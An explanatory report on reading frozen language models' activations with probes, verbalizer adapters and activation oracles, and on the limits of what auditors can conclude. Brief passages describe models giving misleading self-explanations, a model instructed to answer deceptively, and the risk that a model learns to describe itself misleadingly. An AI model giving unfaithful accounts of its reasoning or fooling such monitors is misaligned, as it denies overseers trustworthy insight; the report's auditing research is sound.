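# Reading the internal states of frozen language models with adapters and probes, and what auditors can conclude from them

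## What it means to read a model without changing its weights

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, store what it learned in training, and the developer normally doesn't change them once the model is in service. As the model processes a text, it also computes numbers called activations, which are new for every input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, can train a small separate component that turns activations into a label, a score or a sentence. The model is called "frozen" because its own weights stay the same throughout.

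Much of the interest in reading a model without changing its weights comes from auditing. Suppose a deployed model gives dangerous advice to some users and not to others, and an auditor has to find out why. The auditor can't retrain the model, because the operator won't allow it and a retrained model would no longer be the one that gave the dangerous advice. The easiest remaining option is to ask the model to explain its answer. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a separate computation, a further pass through the network that starts from the answer already given. This pass is not guaranteed to involve whatever drove the answer, and it could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

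There is evidence that models' explanations of themselves can be unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to guess an author's age, then revealed the true age and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, using the word stem "stereotyp" in 68 of 114 sessions. In blind presentation, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. Models' reports about their internal states, such as "I'm uncertain", have a similar problem. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the framing changed the reports even though the functional state stayed fixed.

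Models' explanations of their own behaviour can still be informative. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would flip, and larger models succeeded much more often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best models let a second model correct about a third of its wrong guesses about their behaviour. But in a driving dilemma from the same paper, one model's explanation gave no warning that it would act differently when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on that question. An auditor with only the transcript cannot tell accurate explanations from misleading ones, which is the reason to look at the activations.

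### Activations and linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors passed between layers as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so a token's vector at any depth is its embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers, which are small neural networks, process each token separately. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every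 token in the vocabulary.

In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries, so a recording of a 1,000-token conversation at every layer contains about 131 million numbers. Nobody can interpret them by eye, so the auditor needs a reader, which is any trained component that turns activations into a label, a score or text. We call the model under study the target.

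The simplest reader is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight per entry of $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probability that a label applies, such as "the user wants help with a cyberattack". A researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

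Suppose an activation has three entries instead of 4,096, $x = (0.8, -1.2, 2.0)$, and a probe has $w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0)$ and $b = -1$. The weighted sum is $1.2 - 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6$, the score after adding $b$ is 1.6, and the probability is about 0.83. At the next token the activation might be $(0.2, 1.0, -0.4)$, with a weighted sum of 0.4, a score of −0.6 and a probability of 0.35. To score a whole prompt, the plain method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the weighted sums over all tokens, then adds $b$. Here that gives $(2.6 + 0.4)/2 - 1 = 0.5$, or a probability of 0.62. The operator chooses a threshold above which the system intervenes.

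### Early readers, 2016 to 2024

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes for image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the model so that measuring it would not change it. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

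Later methods produced words instead of labels. The logit lens, from 2020, applies a language model's unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers, giving the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. It needs no training, but it failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One suspected reason is that the same feature can be represented differently at different layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addressed this by training a small correction (a matrix and a constant vector) for each layer of the frozen model.

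In 2024, two methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, extended readings of activations from single words to sentences. A method that describes activations in free text is called a verbalizer. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher records an activation while the model processes one text, substitutes it for a placeholder token in a second prompt that asks for an explanation, and lets the model write. Untrained SelfIE only rescales the activation, $f(h) = \alpha h$. The right $\alpha$ differs from one activation to the next, often within a narrow range, and a small error can produce a confabulation, which is a fluent statement that the activation does not support.

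### Four arrangements called "frozen"

Since then people have used "frozen" for several rather different things, and an auditor who hears the word should ask what exactly stays fixed.

The clearest case is a probe on recorded activations. The target runs as usual, someone copies its activations, and the probe runs on the copy, so the target's weights and computation are the same as they would be without the probe. Probing also takes little compute. Alain and Bengio saved ResNet-50's features to disk once and could then feed 6,000 examples a second to their probes, against about 100 when they ran the network each time. Kramár and colleagues point out that a model in live use computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's. Google runs probes of this kind on user-facing versions of Gemini.

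With a trained input map, the auditor runs the same model twice. The first run is the target's ordinary run, from which the auditor records an activation. In the second run, the model serves as the reader. A small map transforms the activation, and the model receives the result as if it were a token's embedding. Only the map is trained. The adapter that Pepper and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, learns one scaling factor and one constant vector. This method also leaves the target's original computation unchanged, but the auditor has to trust the second run. In that run, the model receives a vector that may not resemble any real token's embedding, and the map that produced it may have learned what a good description usually sounds like.

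Other groups fine-tune a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Pepper and colleagues object that this alters the model under interpretation and may change the representations that the researchers want to study. The objection is serious if the activations come from the altered copy. If the auditor takes them from the original model and gives them to the copy, the activations are sound evidence, but the copy's answers are still open to doubt because its new weights may hold guesses learned from its own training data.

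With the last arrangement the word becomes misleading. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning cheap. Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a second path beside it:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $r \times k$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, there are 65,536 trainable numbers and 16.8 million frozen ones. $B$ starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

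A two-dimensional case makes the effect plain. Let $W$ be the identity matrix and $x = (2, 1)$, so that the original model computes $h = (2, 1)$. Now attach a rank-1 LoRA with $A = (1, 1)$ and $B = (0.5, -1)^\top$. $Ax$ is 3, $BAx$ is $(1.5, -3)$, and the sum is $(3.5, -2)$. Every entry of $W$ is what it was before, and a checksum of the weight file would confirm it. But the next layer receives a different vector, and so does every layer after that. (An engineer can also merge $BA$ into $W$ to save time, and subtract it later to get the original back. While merged, even the weights in use are different.)

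Attaching a LoRA to a target model changes its computation even though its own weights stay frozen. This is how introspection adapters work, which are LoRAs trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measures how adapters change hidden states by subtracting the original states from the adapted ones, for 18 models on 17 tasks. The differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to their mean. Replacing the LoRA's output with one constant vector per matrix preserved 85% of the gain. In a smaller comparison, a LoRA that was active only while the model read the input kept 83% of its gain, while one active only during the answer kept 12%. The adapter therefore has most of its effect before the model produces a word, so an auditor who questions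 the adapted model is questioning it in a state that the deployed model was never in.

That may be harmless. Gröger and colleagues take their results to mean that the original model already had the ability and needed only a push. If so, a LoRA could draw out a truthful report that was already in the model. But they also trained adapters on a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, rules that no model could have known beforehand, and there the adapter itself stored the table. None of these adapters was trained to report on a model's internals, but it seems fair to infer that a LoRA used for auditing can bring out what the target model contains or supply content of its own, and that an auditor can't tell which from the text of the answer.

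### Decodable is not the same as used

Information is decodable if some reader can recover it from the activations, which can happen even when the model has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit classifier, the random first layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, because they rearranged the image in a way that made the digits easier for a linear probe to separate.

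Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they built a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A word kept the same tag in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

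A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe with that much capacity can learn even random tags. This is the main argument for keeping probes simple, and it is stronger when the reader is itself a language model.

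Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time, which makes the task unnaturally easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests had indicated that it was the more selective kind of probe. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain no information about random labels.

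A sensible response is to design the control around the shortcut one actually suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a good example. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer, and since earlier positions succeed more often, a probe could cheat by working out the position. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat that control, by 0.28 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.)

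Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information. In experiments for *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered linguistic properties about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. Testing whether the model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) gave the basic procedure, which is to remove the property from the activation, let the model continue, and check whether its predictions change. In its experiments, high probe accuracy did not guarantee a change.

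In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on nested brackets, where the next closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the activations (correlation 0.67 on the harder versions), but removing the depth direction did not reduce the models' accuracy. Masking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking a random link cut it by about one. The models had only two layers, and further tests suggested that the removed directions play some part in steering the attention, so calling them unused would be too strong.

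The results are less clear-cut on a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each active on few inputs. They ranked these features by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features important only for the probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out data the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, a real but modest difference. In a test on 800 statements, the intervention changed 86 answers from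 True to False and only 4 from False to True, so it did not make the model honest.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some middle-layer activations in image models influenced the models' counts of objects, although probes could barely read the count from them. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

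How much this matters depends on the auditor's purpose. A monitor that flags attack requests has to predict well on the traffic it receives, and it can do that with information the model never uses. An auditor who wants to claim that a particular representation caused the bad advice needs to intervene on it, which requires permission to change the target's activations during a run as well as record them. That experiment leaves the stored weights frozen but changes the model's computation, as attaching a LoRA does.

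## A 4,097-parameter adapter on a frozen Llama model

A probe tests for something the auditor has already thought of. To find something unexpected, the auditor needs a tool that describes activations in words, and Pepper and colleagues built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their adapter, a trained version of SelfIE, has only 4,097 trainable parameters, and training one for a model of this size takes four to six hours on one GPU. The frozen eight-billion-parameter model generates the entire description.

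### From an activation to a sentence

The auditor records an activation $h$ while the target processes some text, then divides it by its length so that only its direction remains. The adapter applies

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$, the bias vector, has 4,096 entries. This map is called scalar affine. It stretches every direction by the same amount and adds the same vector every time. With two entries instead of 4,096, the activation $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If $\alpha = 5$ and $b = (0.5, -1)$, the result is $(3.5, 3)$.

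The auditor then runs the same model again on a prompt in which a user asks what a placeholder word means. The prompt includes the start of the assistant's reply, which ends at an opening quotation mark, where the meaning should follow. The auditor replaces the placeholder's embedding with $f(h)$ at the input layer, and the frozen model continues the reply until it closes the quotation. Untrained SelfIE works the same way but without $b$.

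The auditor can still adjust the injection scale, which multiplies the normalized activation before the map and leaves the bias vector $b$ unchanged. In the small example, the activation contributes $(1.5, 2)$ at scale 0.5 and $(16.5, 22)$ at scale 5.5, while $b$ contributes $(0.5, -1)$ both times. Raising the scale therefore increases the activation's contribution relative to that of $b$.

### The training pairs and the loss

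Each training example pairs a vector with a text describing it. Some of these pairs come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For every feature, an SAE stores a direction in the model's activation space, called the decoder vector, and public collections provide a short label. A language model usually wrote the label from texts on which the feature was active. For the 8B model, Pepper and colleagues had 45,418 such pairs from Goodfire's SAE and more from Llama Scope, a public family of SAEs.

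These labels are unreliable. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the upper layers of Gemma models to label SAE features. They used a language-model judge to filter the labels they had collected for training because the labels varied so much in reliability, and they don't treat even the remaining ones as ground truth.

The other source is Wikipedia. Pepper and colleagues took 49,637 article titles, prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each topic, and recorded the layer-19 activation at the last token of the prompt. From each activation they subtracted the average over all topics, which leaves what distinguishes that topic from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each topic, about 17 on average.

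Training doesn't require the model to write anything. The researchers feed in $f(h)$, followed by the known label $y$ one token at a time, and measure how much probability the model gives to each correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, f(h), y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the label. Training backpropagates the error through the frozen model but updates only $\alpha$ and $b$. Lower loss is better because $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. A loss of 4.834 corresponds to a mean probability of 0.8%, and a loss of 1.787 corresponds to 17%.

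### Most of the gain comes from a constant vector

Pepper and colleagues compared the scalar affine map with simpler and more complex ones. A low-rank map multiplies the activation by two thin matrices, $UV^\top h$, so it can treat some directions differently from others. A full-rank map multiplies the activation by a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The losses below are for pairs held out of training.

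| Map | Trainable numbers | Loss, Llama Scope features | Loss, Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation unchanged | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scalar affine + rank 4 | 37 thousand | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| Scalar affine + rank 64 | 528 thousand | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Low-rank only, rank 4 | 37 thousand | 2.002 | 1.811 |
| Low-rank only, rank 64 | 528 thousand | 1.646 | 1.247 |
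| Full-rank | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

On SAE features, adding the bias vector $b$ to the scale lowers the loss by 2.756. The best map lowers it by 3.215 in total, so $b$ accounts for roughly 85% of the improvement. On the Wikipedia topics, it accounts for about 80%.

That figure should worry an auditor a little, because $b$ is the same for every activation. An adapter consisting of $b$ alone would produce the same sentence whatever the target was doing. Pepper and colleagues tested what that sentence would be by feeding in a vector of zeros. For the adapter trained on Goodfire labels, the output was that the assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives. For the one trained on Wikipedia topics, it was "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A zero vector contains nothing about Tchaikovsky, so this very specific answer was entirely confabulated.

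They also retrained an adapter on labels in capital letters. All its outputs were in capitals at injection scale 0.5, about 80% at 2.1, and 1.4% at 5.5. Its descriptions were most accurate between the lowest and highest of these scales. For a feature about event handling in code, the adapter wrote a generic sentence about explaining a new concept at 0.5, the correct description at 1.3 and 2.1, and something about the prepositions "on" and "at" at 5.5. The bias vector seems to supply the form of a label and a default guess, and the activation has to be strong enough to override the guess.

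So the 85% measures how much easier the labels become to predict, and a good part of that comes from matching the general style of a label. But the trained adapter also describes individual features more accurately than untrained SelfIE, which a constant could not achieve alone. Gröger and colleagues found much the same with LoRAs. Most of the benefit remained when they replaced the LoRAs' output with constant vectors.

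The full-rank map largely memorized the SAE feature labels. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training pairs but stayed at 1.743 on new ones. Yet on Wikipedia topics it beat every other map. Pepper and colleagues tested whether the number of descriptions per vector explained this difference, but the map still overfit with six labels per SAE feature and still did not overfit in the same way with one description per topic. Their leading explanation is that over 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096, which leaves the matrix room to act as a lookup table.

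Simpler maps also transferred better between the Llama datasets. The scalar affine adapter trained on topics described Llama Scope features correctly 41.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the full-rank adapter and 31.3% with no training. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the topic-trained scalar affine adapter scored only 17.1%, below the 28.5% for untrained SelfIE. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small adapter will work on a kind of activation it wasn't trained on.

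### Checking a description by generating text

Those percentages come from generation scoring, a test that does not depend on the training labels being right. The researcher asks the model to write a very short conversation that fits a candidate description. The model then processes that conversation, and the researcher checks whether the SAE feature activates anywhere after the first token. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which it does.

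Suppose the description is "event listener and callback function definitions in code". If ten generated conversations about event listeners all activate the feature, the score is 100%. The test checks whether the description predicts the feature's behaviour, and a wrong description can fail because there is no particular reason for the feature to activate.

Pepper and colleagues let the adapter write six descriptions at six injection scales, kept the one with the best score, and scored it again on fresh conversations so that a lucky first round would not count. For comparison they gave the existing labels six attempts too, either as six identical copies or as the original plus five paraphrases. The hit rates in their February 2026 preprint were:

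| Features | Scalar affine adapter | Label + 5 paraphrases | Label repeated 6 times | Untrained SelfIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 49.2% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | 62.8% | 62.2% | 59.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | 71.4% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 49.1% |

The adapter's advantage is clearest on the 70B model. It leads the repeated labels by about 17 points, but this overstates its advantage because the comparison is between six different descriptions and six copies of one label. Against paraphrases, which are a fairer comparison, it leads by 8 points.

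Pepper and colleagues compare an adapter that beats its training labels to a regression line, which can be closer to the truth than the noisy points it was fitted to. This explanation is plausible for the 70B model. But on Goodfire's 8B features and on Gemma, the adapter only matched the paraphrased labels, so an adapter won't always beat its training labels.

Generation scoring also favors narrow descriptions, because a description can score perfectly while covering only a small part of what activates the feature. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to sort existing texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. For one feature of the 70B model, the description "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had a generation hit rate of 100% but a detection score of 0. Another description, "Technical and historical explanations of software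 and technology", scored 0.86 on detection, but texts generated from it never activated the feature. On Llama Scope features, the original labels had the highest detection score, 0.821, compared with 0.794 for the scalar affine adapter trained on the same set.

A more important limit for an auditor is that both scores need a feature that an SAE can classify as active or inactive. An ordinary activation from the middle of a conversation mixes many features, so checking any one of them can't show whether a sentence about the whole activation is right.

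### Fluent but wrong

The event-listener feature comes from an example in which untrained SelfIE fails badly. At injection scale 1.0 it described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth, at 2.0 as a device that detects and reports an event, and at 3.0 as a formal meeting. The hit rates were 0%, 17% and 3%. All three read like dictionary entries, and nothing in the wording would tell an auditor that the scale was off. The trained adapter gave nearly the same description at all three scales, with hit rates between 98% and 100%. (The label it had to beat, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%, and 51 features shared it.)

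Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this case because it was striking. In the Goodfire set for the 8B model, 30 of 4,541 held-out features similarly went from no hits to a perfect score.

Training the adapter makes the choice of scale matter less, but it still matters. On a project page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give approximate counts for 3,243 features, each tested at six scales. Untrained SelfIE failed at every scale for about half of the features and succeeded at every scale for 9%. The trained adapter failed at every scale for about 31% and succeeded at every scale for about 28%. The bar for success was low, requiring only one hit in ten generated conversations.

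*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found that the untrained methods SelfIE and Patchscopes did much worse than trained verbalizers on activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, especially when the task was to retrieve a particular fact.

### Recovering Wikipedia topics

Pepper and colleagues tested the descriptions generated for topic vectors by using a separate text-embedding model to compare each one with about 50,000 topics. Recall@1 is how often the correct topic ranks first. A full-rank adapter with 16.8 million parameters reached 82.9% at the scale it was trained with, and 93.7% when they tried six scales and counted the best result. The 4,097-parameter adapter reached 79.4% with six scales, and untrained SelfIE reached 1.3%.

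The best-of-six score overstates how well the adapter would work in an audit, because choosing the best description required knowing the correct topic. An auditor who doesn't know the topic can't make that choice, so 82.9% is the more realistic figure for the larger adapter.

Recall@1 also doesn't measure whether the details in a description are true. One of the trained adapter's outputs on the project page is "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". Historians usually say the largest was Leyte Gulf, so at least part of the description is wrong, but the search could still match it to the right topic. The target's prompt also named or described the topic in every case. High recall shows that the adapter can recover a text's subject from an activation, which is useful, but an auditor could usually have learned the subject by reading the text.

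The results improved with model size. In four Qwen-2.5 models, full-rank adapters placed the correct topic in the top 100 for 74% of descriptions at 7 billion parameters and 85% at 72 billion. To separate this improvement from gains in general knowledge, Pepper and colleagues had each model describe the same topics from an ordinary prompt without naming them. That score rose only from 93% to 98%, so the gap between prompting a model and reading its activations with an adapter narrowed from 19 points to 13.

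### The missing link in a two-step question

The most interesting test for auditing is whether the adapter can recover a fact that the target model never writes. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens". Plato, the bridge entity, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Pepper and colleagues state in their plain-language summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that the adapter can often recover the intermediate fact that the model "worked out silently but never stated". If that holds in general, an auditor could detect when a model reasons from a premise that it does not state in its answer.

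The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and for which it could name the bridge entity when asked directly. They sampled 500 of the 5,546 questions that remained, which were 12% of the dataset. A scalar affine adapter trained on Wikipedia topics then described the activations at every layer and token. It named the bridge entity for 455 of the 500 prompts (91.0%), compared with 282 (56.4%) for untrained SelfIE.

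The 91.0% is the share of prompts for which at least one description contained the entity's name or an alias. Each prompt had 6,400 descriptions, ten for every combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions, so 91.0% is not the probability that a single description is right. Untrained SelfIE had the same number of chances, so the adapter certainly brought some improvement.

On the 280 prompts where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the entity, compared with 0.38% for untrained SelfIE. At the adapter's rate, about 270 of the 6,400 descriptions for a typical prompt would name the entity. The rate may well be lower for the other 175 prompts, where only the trained adapter succeeded, since those were presumably harder.

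An auditor who does not know the answer and draws one description at random has about a 96% chance of getting one that doesn't name the bridge entity. That description probably won't look like a failure, because the adapter has learned to name specific encyclopedic subjects and does so even for a vector of zeros. Drawing more descriptions makes a hit more likely, but the auditor still has to recognize it. The researchers could search for "Plato" because the dataset identified it as the bridge entity.

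The average is too pessimistic in one respect because it includes tokens that come before the model could have known whom the question was about. Hits also cluster, as the project page's detailed map shows for a question about the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. The bridge entity is Pablo Neruda and the answer is Chile. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, Neruda appeared in all ten descriptions at each layer from 14 to 26. An auditor who looked for names recurring across neighbouring layers might well have noticed him. A fair test would involve choosing such a rule in advance, applying it without knowing the answers, and counting how often the top name is correct.

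Even then, the name could have come from the reader. The selection kept only questions for which the model can name the author when given the book, and the reader is the same model, so it can too. If the activation contains only the title *The Republic*, the second run can still supply "Plato". This is close to text inversion, in which a reader reconstructs the input and answers from that.

Some results suggest that this is a real possibility. When Pepper and colleagues used an adapter trained on SAE features, it detected the entity in only 66.4% of prompts and often named the current input token. The words of the prompt are evidently easy to read from the activations. In the Neruda example, nine of ten descriptions already named him at layer 6, on the last piece of the word "Poems". By then the model had read a reference to the author but nothing about a birthplace. It may have already retrieved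 Neruda, or it may have represented only the title, and the reader supplied his name.

A researcher could separate these explanations by running the adapter on sentences that mention the same book but don't call for its author, such as a question about its page count. If "Neruda" appeared just as often, the reading would be evidence about the title and not about the model's reasoning. To show that the model used Neruda to reach "Chile", the researcher would also have to change that part of the activation and see whether the answer changed.

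### Should the reader be the same model?

Pepper and colleagues argue that the interpreter should be identical to the target model. A fine-tuned copy, such as a LoRA-trained activation oracle, may lose some ability to interpret the target's representations, and its millions of added parameters can learn to produce plausible descriptions that the activation doesn't support. A scalar affine adapter scales every direction equally, so it can't learn a separate guess for each kind of input.

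*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to explain its own computations generally worked better than fine-tuning a different model to explain them, even when the other model was much more capable. This is some evidence for using a copy of the target model as the reader. But those copies were fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that the reader's weights have to stay identical to the target's.

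A reader can also work well without being derived from the target model. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a decoder trained on Llama's activations needed only a new adapter to read Qwen3-4B's activations, and it did slightly better than the corresponding setup in which Qwen3-4B explained itself. Meng and colleagues likewise report that a lightweight adapter let their verbalizer explain SAE features from other models.

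The argument from simplicity holds only for the smallest adapters. The full-rank adapter was the most accurate on Wikipedia topics, but its 16.8 million parameters give it much more capacity to produce invented patterns. Pepper and colleagues describe frozen and fine-tuned readers as complementary and leave combining them to future work.

The bridge-entity test exposes a weakness of using a reader identical to the target. Such a reader can infer the same answers from its own training, and those answers will tend to be right in the same cases as the target's. A reader trained without any mention of Plato would be worse at describing the activation, but if it produced his name, the name must have come from the target.

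An auditor has very little to inspect in the frozen reader, so its habits are easier to identify than those of a fine-tuned copy. The auditor can feed the adapter a zero vector, see its default answer, and distrust readings that resemble it. It is unclear whether the adapter would find anything in an actual audit. Pepper and colleagues list recovering hidden objectives and detecting changes after fine-tuning as tasks that fine-tuned readers have been used for and that their own reader "might address with appropriate extensions", but they did not test it on either. They also warn that a model might learn to produce misleading descriptions of itself.

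## Activation oracles: a fine-tuned copy that answers questions about activations

The Llama adapter describes an activation, but an auditor can't ask it about anything in particular. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a reader that takes activations and an open-ended question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and writes an answer. The reader is a copy of the language model fine-tuned on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers teach language models to answer questions about images.

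The copy needs this training because an ordinary model has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats that mismatch as the main weakness of Patchscopes and similar untrained methods. It also notes that LatentQA's learned translation from activations to text may not generalize.

Training the copy requires correct answers, but nobody can read these directly from activations. Pan and colleagues therefore used activations from prompts they chose. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote questions whose answers follow from the instruction. In some examples, the copy gets activations only from the conversation after the instruction, so it has to detect the instruction's effect on those later tokens.

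*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the approach works. They reused the LatentQA questions, added much more data, and tested the readers on tasks unlike their training. They call these readers activation oracles and built them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

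### How activations enter the question

For the three open models, the oracle is a copy of the target with a rank-64 LoRA on every linear layer. The LoRA adds 524,288 trainable numbers to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 128 times as many as the whole scalar affine adapter has. The researchers switch the LoRA off whenever they record activations, so the recordings come from the original model. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

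Suppose the auditor has recorded three activations from layer 18 while the target read a film review. The prompt to the oracle is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. Then, at each question mark, the software adds the recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

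$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. As with the Llama adapter, only the direction of $v_i$ matters, but here multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ makes the added vector as long as $h_i$, the activation already there. For example, let $h = (6, 8)$, which has length 10, and $v = (0.3, -0.4)$, which has length 0.5. The direction of $v$ is $(0.6, -0.8)$, the rescaled vector is $(6, -8)$, and the sum is $(12, 0)$. Making $v$ a hundred times longer would give the same sum, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without separate calibration. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

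Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew during training, by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. Adding a vector of matched length solved the problem.

### Three kinds of training data

Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples. About 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about instructions. Another 336,000, made from seven labelled datasets, are yes/no questions such as whether a review is negative, a statement is true or a sentence is in the present tense.

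For the other 600,000 examples, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of web text or chat logs and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after it. (The paper gives the maximum as 20 tokens in its main text and 50 in its appendix.) These examples need no labels because the text already contains the answers, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

An oracle can take a shortcut on the yes/no questions by reconstructing the review from the activations and judging that text, which is called text inversion. To make this harder, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only a single activation for two-thirds of those examples. They also varied the activation's position, because oracles that always received the same position generalized poorly.

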